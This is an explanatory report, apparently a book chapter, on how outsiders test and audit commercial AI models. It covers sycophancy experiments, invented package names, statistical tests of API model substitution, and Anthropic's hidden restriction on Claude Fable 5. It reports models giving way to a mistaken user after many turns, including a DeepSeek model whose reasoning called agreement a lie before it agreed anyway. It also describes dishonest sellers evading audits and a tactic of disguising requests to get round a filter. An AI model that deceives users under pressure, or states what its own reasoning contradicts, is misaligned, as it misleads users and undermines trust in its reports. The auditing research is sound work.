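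None of this settles who was right about Claude and the midterms. The small gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in February favours IFPG, but the result for Opus 4.1 favours Anthropic. Testing the consumer product avoids this dispute. States United's *AI and Elections* did that for ChatGPT and Google AI and found that they still gave voters incomplete and inconsistent answers. But testing by hand is slow, and OpenAI's terms forbid automating it on ChatGPT. The companies can compare the two versions much more easily, and Anthropic could have put IFPG's questions through both and published the scores.

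### Puzzles too long to answer

An outside test can also find a weakness that is partly caused by the test itself. The best-known case is *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple. They gave puzzles to pairs of models, one that reasons at length before answering and one that doesn't, such as DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and made each puzzle harder by adding pieces.

The ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on easy puzzles and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but both kinds' accuracy fell to zero on hard ones. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning delays this collapse but that the models eventually meet "the same fundamental limitations".

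One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks need 1,023 moves and 15 need 32,767. If a model uses ten tokens per move, the answer for 15 disks takes about 330,000 tokens, far more than the tested models could produce in one reply. A model would then fail even if it understood the puzzle perfectly.

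*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes this objection. It adds that some of the puzzles had no solution, so the automatic grader marked models wrong for failing to do the impossible. It also argues that a long solution isn't necessarily a difficult one, and recommends accepting answers in other forms, such as a program that would print the moves. (One of its authors thanks Claude Opus for "doing the bulk of the writing", so a model from one of the tested companies helped to draft the defence.)

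The objection is a stronger answer to the claim about fundamental limits than to the other claims. Output limits can't explain why reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones on the easiest puzzles, and that finding matters to customers who pay by the token. The original result is now mainly of historical interest, because models sold in late 2026 can write and run a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks.

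### Twenty-five rounds of disagreement

Two experiments from 2026 are more relevant to current models, and both show how the size of a research budget can affect the findings. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of the truth. Earlier tests usually challenged the model once or for a few turns. *SPINE* used a second model to play a stubborn, mistaken user who raised a new argument every turn, for up to 25 turns.

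In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal and still firmly maintained this at turn 9, but it agreed with the user at turn 12. Its reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correcting note, but the reply contained no such note.

The table shows the percentage of conversations in which each commercial model ended up asserting the false claim or stereotype in its own voice.

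| Model | False claims, 5 turns | False claims, 25 turns | Stereotypes, 5 turns | Stereotypes, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |

These figures include some cases, at most 8%, in which the model couldn't give the right answer to begin with. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the conversations, including its own. A human who checked 100 of the judgements agreed with 88, which is decent, but the judgements could still be somewhat biased towards Sonnet 5. Few real users would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns, though someone who has talked to a chatbot for weeks about a mistaken medical theory might argue for nearly as long.

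Tang and colleagues say their API budget limited them to 100 questions of each kind. Each new turn resends the whole conversation, so a 25-turn conversation uses roughly 22 times as much input as a five-turn one. With 100 questions, they could show that all four models give way. But the nine-point gap between Claude and GPT on false claims could easily be chance, so a buyer can't tell which of these two, the best of the four, gives way less.

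The API also limited the study's examination of models' reasoning. Where that reasoning was accessible, it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses that Tang and colleagues analysed, so the model was apparently giving the user an answer that its own reasoning contradicted. O'Reilly noted that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI return only summaries of their proprietary models' reasoning. Outsiders are therefore much less likely to detect such contradictions in those models.

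Developers had acknowledged the general problem. Anthropic wrote in its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are different models from the one in this study, that they are less honest under pressure than their predecessors. Customers can also learn from an experiment like SPINE roughly how many turns of pressure it takes to make a model dishonest.

### Software packages that don't exist

Programmers usually rely on packages of other people's code, which they install from public registries. A model that writes code will often name packages to install, but sometimes it names one that doesn't exist. An attacker can then register that name, fill the package with malware, and wait for someone to install it on the model's advice.

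In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), the independent researcher Churilov tested five models with nearly 40,000 programming requests each. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages each model mentioned didn't exist, about the same rate as for the commercial models of 2024. All five models invented the same 104 package names, among others. Churilov estimates that a similar survey would cost about $1,160 in API fees, or just over half a cent per answer.

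Cost still affected the results. Churilov ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini on its lowest reasoning setting to save money, and it returned no usable code for 31.5% of requests. OpenAI could fairly object to either of the model's rankings. It had the highest rate of invented packages per package mentioned, but the lowest per request, because empty answers can't contain invented packages.

Churilov has also had to correct the work. In earlier versions of the paper, he checked names against old package lists and so counted some real packages as inventions. Checking against the live registries in November 2026 lowered every model's rate by about a fifth and cut the list of shared inventions from 127 to 104. A developer who objected to the original numbers would have been right, although developers' objections to outside tests are sometimes self-serving.

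Churilov's list of invented names had been accidentally public for six months, which made it possible to check whether attackers used it. Someone had claimed about 1% of the names by then, the same rate as for names that had never been public. The data rule out an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points from the exposure.

Anyone willing to spend $1,160 could have compiled much the same list, so keeping it secret would have protected little. This is rare direct evidence against the companies' argument that publishing a weakness helps attackers, though it probably doesn't apply to weaknesses that are hard to find.

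Mamirov and colleagues found that hallucination was among the largest gaps in companies' public documentation. A model card could report in one line how often the model recommends software packages that don't exist, and a programmer who read it would know to check package names before installing them.

### What questions alone can establish

All of these tests except the fine-tuning experiments relied mainly on black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as the minimum for a useful audit. Black-box access produces evidence about the actual system instead of the developer's description of it, works on any kind of model, and carries less risk than handing over the weights. The paper also says the results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice, but given Scarso's results, this applies only to the version the auditor queried.

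Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a rigorous audit needs more than the ability to query a model. An auditor who can see the model's internal workings can attack it more effectively and study the causes of its behaviour. An auditor who can read the developer's documents and internal test results knows where to look for weaknesses. The two papers are compatible, since query access can be a necessary minimum without being enough for a rigorous audit.

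Black-box tests are good at proving that a failure exists. If a model gives a false registration deadline, anyone can check the answer without knowing how the model works internally. These tests can also estimate how often a failure occurs on a particular set of questions, but they are much worse at showing that a model is safe. GPT-5.6 Terra never endorsed a stereotype within five turns of SPINE, so a researcher who stopped there would have reported a perfect score. By turn 25, the model had endorsed one in a fifth of conversations.

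Causes are even harder to identify through paid access. Betley's controls narrowed the possibilities considerably, but researchers needed access to GPT-4o's internals to find a pattern they could strengthen or weaken. Companies can also see how often real users run into a problem, as Anthropic did with voting advice, while outsiders have to guess.

Finally, testing through an API cannot show whether the company already knew about a weakness. OpenAI seems to have learned of emergent misalignment from outsiders. Sycophancy was already public knowledge, and Wang and colleagues cite an OpenAI publication as an example of it in a deployed product. On voting, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published election policies describing what they intend their models to do. In the replies that Bot Mutiny reports, no company offered its own error rate to compare with IFPG's.

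These cases are not a reliable guide to how often developers disclose a weakness before outsiders find it. Researchers choose questions that look unanswered, and journals and newspapers prefer surprising results. Someone who pays to run a test and then finds the result already in the system card has nothing new to publish, so cases where the developer disclosed the weakness first mostly go unrecorded.

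## Checking whether an API serves the model it names

A test result describes the model that answered on the day of the test. Suppose another researcher repeats the Welsh medicines test six months later and finds far fewer errors. The first researcher may have made a mistake, the company may have fixed the fault, or the API may now serve a different model under the same name. Outside researchers often can't tell which of these happened, though the company usually can.

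### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In 2023, many users thought GPT-4 had got worse since its release. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the versions from March and June of that year. In the revised paper, they gave each version 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and asked it to think step by step about whether each number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while the older GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four, because the June version skipped the steps and almost always just answered that the number wasn't prime.

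A blog post, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that a change in behaviour isn't a loss of ability. It argued that a model acquires its abilities during months of expensive initial training, and that cheaper fine-tuning later changes how it uses them. The paper's first version had tested only primes, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. The bloggers tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers with no prime factor below 30. The March version called nearly all of them prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite. The bloggers concluded that neither version could test for primes and that only the guess had changed.

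The March version appears somewhat better than that in the revised results, where it recognised 98% of the primes and 70% of the composites. Chen and colleagues had drawn their composites at random, so most had a small factor, which the March version could apparently often find by working through the steps. Without the instruction to think step by step, the gap between the versions was much smaller (59.6% against 51.0%). Most of the decline therefore came from the June version not following an instruction, which supports the bloggers' distinction. But the bloggers acknowledged that the distinction does little to help someone whose software has stopped working.

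OpenAI offered the two versions separately as dated snapshots, so this wasn't a silent change. The bloggers complained that it kept such snapshots for only a few months. Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had declined, but thought the lack of release notes "may be the biggest story here".

### What can change behind a name

A company can point an old name at a newer model. It can also quantize a model, storing its weights less precisely, for example in 4 or 8 bits each instead of 16. This saves memory and money but slightly changes the answers. A dishonest seller can answer some or all requests with a cheaper model than the one it names.

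A model's answers can also change while its weights stay the same, because of a fault in the company's servers or new standing instructions. Three times in 2025, users of X received a version of xAI's Grok with altered instructions. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the other.

Substitution is a particular worry when a company sells access to somebody else's model. Several companies may offer the same open-weight model at competing prices, and customers can't see whether the cheapest one is really serving that model. OpenAI and Anthropic set the prices of their own models, so they have less need to substitute another, although a smaller model would still save them computing power.

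### The audit as a statistical test

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) treats the problem as a hypothesis test. Let *P*<sub>spec</sub>(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the advertised model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and let *P*<sub>actual</sub>(*y* | *x*) be the same probability for the API. If the seller is honest, the two are equal for every prompt. The auditor collects answers from the API and calculates how surprising they would be if the two were equal. A good test rarely accuses an honest seller and has high power, meaning it is likely to catch a dishonest one.

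A seller can make substitution harder to detect by sending only a share *q* of requests to a cheaper model. The auditor then samples from a mixture, *P*<sub>actual</sub> = (1 − *q*)*P*<sub>spec</sub> + *qP*<sub>cheap</sub>, which is close to the named model's distribution, *P*<sub>spec</sub>, when *q* is small. A seller can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the named model, or stop returning token probabilities.

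Cai and colleagues tried the following tests on open-weight models such as Llama 3.

| Test | What they found |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognise a model's style | About 50% accuracy in telling a model from its quantized version, which is no better than guessing |
| Ask the model what it is | It may name its family but not reliably its size or precision, and hidden instructions can change the answer |
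| Compare scores on a benchmark | Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a multiple-choice exam, and its 8-bit version 77.8% |
| Compare single answers word for word, with randomness switched off | No exact match between the APIs and a local copy in 100 queries |
| Compare many answers statistically | Mostly missed 8-bit versions of smaller models, and failed on larger ones when only 20% of answers came from the 8-bit version |
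| Compare token probabilities | The most sensitive test, but it needs a trusted copy and an API that returns probabilities |

The statistical comparison comes from *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024). It counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Let *a* be the average count for two answers from a trusted copy of the model, *b* the average for two answers from the API, and *c* the average for one of each. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is *a* + *b* − 2*c*. If the API serves the same model, the three averages are about equal and the MMD is near zero. If *a* and *b* are both 12 and *c* is 9, the MMD is 6. The auditor then pools the answers and randomly splits them into two sets many times to see how often chance alone gives an MMD that large.

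Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models in simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each. In summer 2024 they applied it to 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one company). Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of the Llama weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A difference doesn't prove cheating, because Cai and colleagues found that ordinary differences in serving software can also produce a positive result.

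### The rank test

Gao's test repeats each prompt several times, which a dishonest seller might notice. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents an audit whose queries look more like ordinary traffic.

1. Take 100 prompts from real conversations. Send each one once to the API and 100 times to a trusted copy of the model, using the same settings and a limit of 30 tokens.
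2. Score every answer with the trusted copy. At each position, the copy ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that actually appear.
3. For each prompt, find the fraction *r* of the trusted copy's 100 scores that are lower than the API's score, breaking ties at random.
4. Check whether the 100 fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

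If the API serves the same model, its answer is simply one more draw from the same distribution, so *r* is equally likely to fall anywhere. Another model's answers will often contain tokens that the trusted copy ranks lower, which pushes the fractions towards 1. Zhu and colleagues measure the unevenness with the Cramér–von Mises statistic. With the *n* fractions sorted from smallest to largest, it is

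ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ [(2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*<sub>(*i*)</sub>]²

With four prompts, perfectly even fractions would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Fractions of 0.10, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90 give a statistic of about 0.02, while 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give about 0.61. The auditor rejects the seller's claim if an honest API would produce a statistic at least as large as the observed one less than 5% of the time.

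An audit therefore takes 100 paid requests and 10,000 answers generated on the auditor's own computer. Zhu and colleagues report the test's statistical power averaged over substitution rates from 0 to 100%, so the figures in the table aren't detection rates for any particular seller. Random guessing would score about 0.05.

| What the seller serves instead | Rank test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B in 4 bits | 0.392 | 0.214 |
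| Llama 3.2 3B in 4 bits | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B in 4 bits | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B in 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Llama 3.2 3B in 8 bits | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B in 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Mistral or Gemma with a hidden jailbreak prompt | 0.858–0.895 | 0.753–0.816 |

Both tests mostly fail to detect the 8-bit versions. This matters less if their answers are almost as good, but the difference could be small on average and still be larger in some languages, such as Welsh.

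*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that prompts with many plausible answers exposed a small 4-bit model in 42% of queries, while a more predictable prompt exposed it in only 6%, hardly more than the false alarm rate of about 5%. If a tenth of requests go to that model, each query with an open-ended prompt has a 4.2% chance of exposing it, so about 72 queries give a 95% chance of exposing it at least once.

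The rank test can be less sensitive to trivial differences than MMD. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral on Hugging Face's API, MMD flagged a difference in every trial because the service left out a space at the start of each answer. After they restored the space, MMD flagged a difference in 21% of trials. The rank test flagged one in 19% of trials without the correction.

Honest sellers also choose different settings, often without documenting them. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, calibrated both tests to tolerate a range of legitimate settings. With 200 requests, neither could then detect a seller that replaced 10% of answers. The company's own test first adjusts for differences that affect the whole batch, then counts the individual answers that still look unlikely. It caught the main substitutes between 33% and 100% of the time, but the results depended heavily on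 how the auditor sent the requests. The test caught one copy of an older release 42% of the time with fixed settings and short answers, but almost never with the seller's default settings and longer answers. The comparison may favour the company's own test, but the problem is real because auditors seldom know a seller's exact settings.

### When there is no trusted copy

The rank test doesn't work for most of the models in this dispute because an auditor can download Llama but not Claude or GPT. An auditor can instead compare an API's current outputs with its earlier ones. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the reply. These vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers looked for jumps in the averages.

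Over more than four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes, nearly all in open-weight models and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. But the method works only if an API returns token probabilities, which Claude's doesn't. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter returned them.

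In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect model changes using only the text an API returns. They look for prompts where two candidates for the first token are almost exactly tied. Even at the lowest randomness setting, an unchanged model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other, but a tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public change log confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected requests for an older Mistral model to an entirely different one with a newer name.

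Neither method can show what changed or whether the API served the right model to begin with. Both are cheap enough to run continuously and are useful mainly for deciding when to repeat a test.

An auditor can check an unofficial reseller against the developer's own API. *KBF* (2026) does this by probing the limits of each model's knowledge, and it detected all 155 substitutions in its experiments with no false alarms in 16 controls. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 unofficial resellers in the code of 187 academic papers. Many of the papers' authors work in places such as China, where the official APIs aren't available.

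Zhang and colleagues audited three of the resellers. Eleven of the 24 endpoints they checked failed to match the fingerprint of the model they advertised. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's API and about 37% through each reseller. Researchers who relied on one of these services could blame Google for another model's mistakes. However, fingerprints are only probabilistic evidence, and the audit did not cover the other 14 resellers.

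### Three faults in August 2025

In early August 2025, users began complaining that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, attributed the problem to three faults in its servers.

The first began on 5 August and misrouted 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. On 25 August, a configuration error began to put odd tokens into some answers, such as Thai characters in a reply to an English question. Code deployed at about the same time exposed a compiler bug that could make the software drop the most likely next token. Anthropic confirmed that this bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it had affected other models too.

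Suppose Sonnet 4 normally answered 10% of a researcher's questions incorrectly, but 30% when requests went to the wrong server. With 16% of requests misrouted, the measured error rate would be about 13%. In practice, a user whose request reached a wrong server was likely to stay on it, so one tester might have measured 10% and another 30% in the same hour. Someone testing through Amazon probably would not have noticed the problem, because misrouting there peaked at 0.18%.

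Anthropic said that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders can't verify this, but the details make the explanation believable. The company admitted that its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also slowed the investigation by limiting which conversations engineers could read. A company may therefore not know that its API has stopped serving the model properly.

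### Claude Code in spring 2026

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, made similar complaints in March and April 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that people reported very different symptoms depending on when and how they used it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives three causes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because some users had faced long waits. It told users about this inside the product, and reversed it on 7 April after they complained.
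- On 26 March, it tried to save time by deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Wider tests later showed that this had lowered one score by 3%, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

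Anthropic said the API wasn't affected, so a researcher using the API could have correctly reported that the model was working normally, even though Claude Code users were right to complain. Anthropic also wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models, but it later chose to weaken Claude Fable 5's answers about AI development.

### Retired models

Once a company retires a closed model, researchers can no longer repeat tests of it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for ongoing and comparative studies. The company retires old models to make room for new ones, and says the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number.

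In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. The promise, quoted in Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation*, also covers models with significant internal use. Keeping the weights prevents their permanent loss but gives outsiders no access in the meantime. Anthropic hopes to make past models available again but hasn't said when. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but, contrary to its usual practice, didn't shut the model down completely. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that Anthropic made no similar commitment for future models.

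A company could help researchers without keeping every old model running. For example, it could load a retired model for one week a year and accept requests in bulk. This would be too slow for most customers but good enough for someone checking a published result.

### What a developer could publish

The simplest measure is a fixed model version whose dated name always refers to the same weights at the same precision. This isn't sufficient, because the faults of August 2025 affected models whose names hadn't changed. A change log would need to cover the servers, default settings and standing instructions as well as the model, with dates and the share of requests affected. Anthropic published much of this in two reports, but only after weeks of complaints. If each answer also carried a code for the configuration that produced it, a tester could discard the affected answers instead of repeating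 the whole study.

Companies have some reason to keep their logs brief. From a detailed log, attackers could learn when a company has changed its defences, and rivals could learn how it runs its servers. But a company could log the date its safeguards changed without explaining how they changed.

Cai and colleagues also recommend that APIs return token probabilities. Companies worry that these probabilities help rivals copy their models, but detecting a change takes very few of them. A developer could return probabilities only for the first token of the model's reply to the letter "x", which would be of almost no use to a rival. A dishonest company could fake the result by storing the old reply, so this check would work best for catching accidental changes and unannounced updates.

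Secure hardware offers stronger proof, because some recent chips can run a model in a sealed area and certify which weights they used. When Cai and colleagues tried this with 64 simultaneous requests, the system produced about 3% fewer tokens per second. Customers would have to trust the chip maker instead of the AI company, and the AI company would have to agree to take part.

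## Claude Fable 5 and the restriction users could not see

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its launch post listed filters on three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. The weaker Claude Opus 4.8 would handle flagged requests, and Anthropic promised that users "will be informed whenever this occurs". Page 13 of the 319-page system card described a fourth restriction, which the launch post left out. If a request seemed to be about building frontier language models, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful without telling the user.

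### How to weaken an answer

Anthropic has since rewritten that part of the card, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay from the day after the release, quotes the original in full. Anthropic gave three examples of how it might limit the model:

- Prompt modification changes the text the model receives, for instance by adding an instruction the user can't see.
- A steering vector is a set of numbers that the company adds to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in some direction. OpenAI's researchers did something similar when they made GPT-4o malicious by strengthening one pattern.
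- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small add-on to the model. The company can attach it for some requests and leave it off for others.

Anthropic didn't specify which of these it used. It expected them to make the model worse at this kind of work, such as designing AI chips or the systems that train a model across many computers, and to have little other effect. According to the card, early prototypes also caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of apparent distress. The launched version didn't increase those signs of distress. A customer using one of the prototypes would probably have reported the reasoning failures as a bug.

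Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Most customers would therefore rarely encounter it, but the few it was aimed at might encounter it often. Suppose 10,000 organisations send 1,000 requests each. The restriction would affect 3,000 of those 10 million requests. If they all came from ten organisations, each would get 300 weakened answers on average, or 30% of its total. Organisations that train models probably send far more requests than average, which would make the share smaller, but Anthropic's two figures aren't enough to calculate it.

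### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic feared that Fable 5 would speed up other developers, who might then build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards, though it said it was unsure how serious this risk was. It also pointed out that its terms already forbid using Claude to develop competing models, and that a technical restriction works even on people who ignore contracts.

The card gives mixed support for the first reason. Anthropic wrote that recent models can accelerate their own development, but it also judged Mythos 5, the same model without some of the safeguards, well below its human engineers at AI research. It also hadn't seen AI double its own pace of progress for a sustained period. A model could still help a rival a good deal without reaching that level.

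The restriction would also protect Anthropic's business. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who objected that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's. On that view, the frontier still advances, and Anthropic gets further ahead. Anthropic could answer that it is more careful than its rivals, but that would be its own assessment.

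The original passage gave no reason for hiding the restriction, but the essay on silent safeguards suggests one. Many automated attacks on a filter work by sending a request, checking whether the filter flags it, then changing the wording and trying again. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had recently used this method against Anthropic's filters. If the filter gives no sign that it has flagged a request, the attacker has to judge whether each answer is slightly worse than it should have been, which is much harder.

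The essay also makes the good objection that if silence were such a strong defence, Anthropic would presumably have used it against cyberattacks, where the danger seems greater. One commenter thought that well-funded Chinese developers would learn to recognise the weakened answers within hours. Another doubted this, because someone who had never seen the model's full ability would have nothing to compare them with. The second commenter seems right, but honest researchers would have had the same difficulty recognising weakened answers.

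### Failure or block?

The backlash began within hours of the release, both from longstanding critics of Anthropic's closed models and from AI safety experts who usually side with the company. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert accepted that the restriction would affect few users, but he was concerned that they included people who help others understand and use AI.

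Much safety research involves training models or examining their internals, so it looks a lot like frontier development. The essay's author asked friends in the field whether their projects would trigger the restriction. Almost none of them could tell, and they hesitated to use Fable 5 at all. They also couldn't report mistakes they couldn't see, whereas Anthropic's earlier filters had improved partly because users reported harmless requests that the filters had blocked.

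Testers could not tell whether the model had failed at a task or had been restricted from doing it well. If Fable 5 writes a poor program for training a language model across 1,000 chips, it may lack the skill or Anthropic may have limited it, and only Anthropic knows which. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports fears that academics would no longer be able to benchmark the model.

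The methods for detecting a silent change wouldn't have helped much. For example, sending an API the letter "x" every hour would not detect a restriction that applies only to requests about building models. A tester could disguise such a request as something harmless and see whether the answer improved, but that might count as bypassing a safeguard, which requires Anthropic's permission.

### What a fallback does to a score

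A visible fallback also changes test results, but the tester can see it happen. Let *S* be the strong model's score, *W* the weak model's score, and *q* the share of tasks that go to the weak model. The measured score is

*M* = (1 − *q*)*S* + *qW*

If the strong model scores 80%, the weak one scores 50% and a fifth of the tasks fall back to the weak model, the measured score is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 74%. A tester who knows the fallback rate *q* and the weak model's score *W* can calculate the strong model's score as (74 − 0.2 × 50)/0.8 = 80%.

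A tester who doesn't know *q* can't work out the 80% score from the measured 74%. The same 74% could come from a model that scores 74% with no fallback, 76.7% with a tenth of the tasks falling back, or 90% with two fifths falling back. The hidden restriction made the score even harder to work out, because *W* was unknown too. Anyone could buy access to Opus 4.8 and measure it separately, but Anthropic didn't sell the weakened Fable 5 on its own.

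Even with a visible fallback, the formula assumes that flagged tasks are like the others. Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a programming test, suggest they may not be. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Fable 5 fell back to Opus in 20.9% of trials, so it should have scored about 86.9% if the flagged tasks were typical, but it scored 84.3%. A tester who had only the Fable and Opus scores would have estimated the unrestricted model at 84.7%, more than three points too low. Perhaps Mythos 5 had its biggest advantage on the flagged tasks, or perhaps Opus did badly at finishing work that another model had started. The gap could also be due to chance, since the Mythos and Opus scores rest on 445 trials each.

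The value of *q* depends heavily on the test. Anthropic put fallback at under 5% of ordinary sessions. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, recorded it in about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly on scientific questions. Evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents. The effect of the hidden restriction would probably also have depended on the test. It might have affected 0.03% of all traffic but spoiled a large part of a benchmark on training language models.

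Evaluators also had to decide how to handle the flagged questions, and that choice could affect a score more than the model's ability did. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes two sets of scores from the testing firm Vals AI. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, Fable scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and ranked second. When Vals counted refusals as failures, Fable scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. Vals' overall index fell only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%.

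Both GPQA scores are accurate. The first is what customers get if they set up the fallback, and the second is what they get without it. Neither is the underlying model's score, which outsiders couldn't measure because they couldn't buy Mythos 5.

### The reversal

After a backlash, Anthropic announced late on 10 June, Californian time, that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason for each refusal. It called the hidden version "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. frb1 reproduces the statement from the company's developer account in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*.

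In the statement, Anthropic also finally explained why it had hidden the filter. People can probe a visible filter, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said an invisible filter could be narrower, which let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives. It warned that making the filter visible would cause more false positives until it had improved the system.

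Suppose a hidden filter wrongly weakens the answers to ten of a researcher's 1,000 requests, while a visible one wrongly diverts 50. Someone who only wants help with their code might prefer the hidden filter. A tester would much prefer the visible one, because they could set aside the 50 diverted answers. With the hidden filter, they couldn't tell which ten answers were weakened, so they would have to doubt all 1,000. One commenter on the essay had already been switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine learning paper. The answer was good enough that the commenter wouldn't have known without the notice.

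Anthropic kept the restriction itself. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether. Outsiders had little time to try the changed policy. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June after a US government export-control directive. It later restored access.

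### Disclosed, but not usable

Anthropic published the policy on the day of release, in a paragraph of a 319-page document, so critics who called it secret were only half right. Outsiders probably wouldn't have discovered the policy otherwise, since it would have affected only about three in every 10,000 requests. Readers found the paragraph within hours, and Anthropic changed the policy in less than two days.

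From the card, users knew that Anthropic would weaken some answers and roughly which subjects were at risk, but they couldn't tell whether it had weakened a particular answer. They could only distrust every answer near those subjects or use another model. The short notice that now accompanies each fallback is far more useful to a tester than the card's explanation because it identifies the affected answers.

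The launch post made matters worse by listing three filters and promising to tell users about fallbacks, which gave the impression that Fable 5 had no hidden restrictions. The promise was technically true, because the fourth restriction didn't send requests to another model.

As with the blackmail test, Anthropic drew criticism for something it had disclosed itself. A company that weakened its model in the same way without disclosing it might never have been caught. Willison (2026) believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced a silent intervention of this kind. We can't infer from one announced case how many unannounced ones there are, at Anthropic or elsewhere.

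Anthropic's correction left an incomplete record, too. The card's changelog lists the 11 June changes, including the removal of a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier safeguards. But the passage on safeguards no longer includes the original description, and the current card has only a brief mention of "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" in the part on model welfare. The three methods and the 0.03% estimate are still available mainly because other people copied them.

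### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

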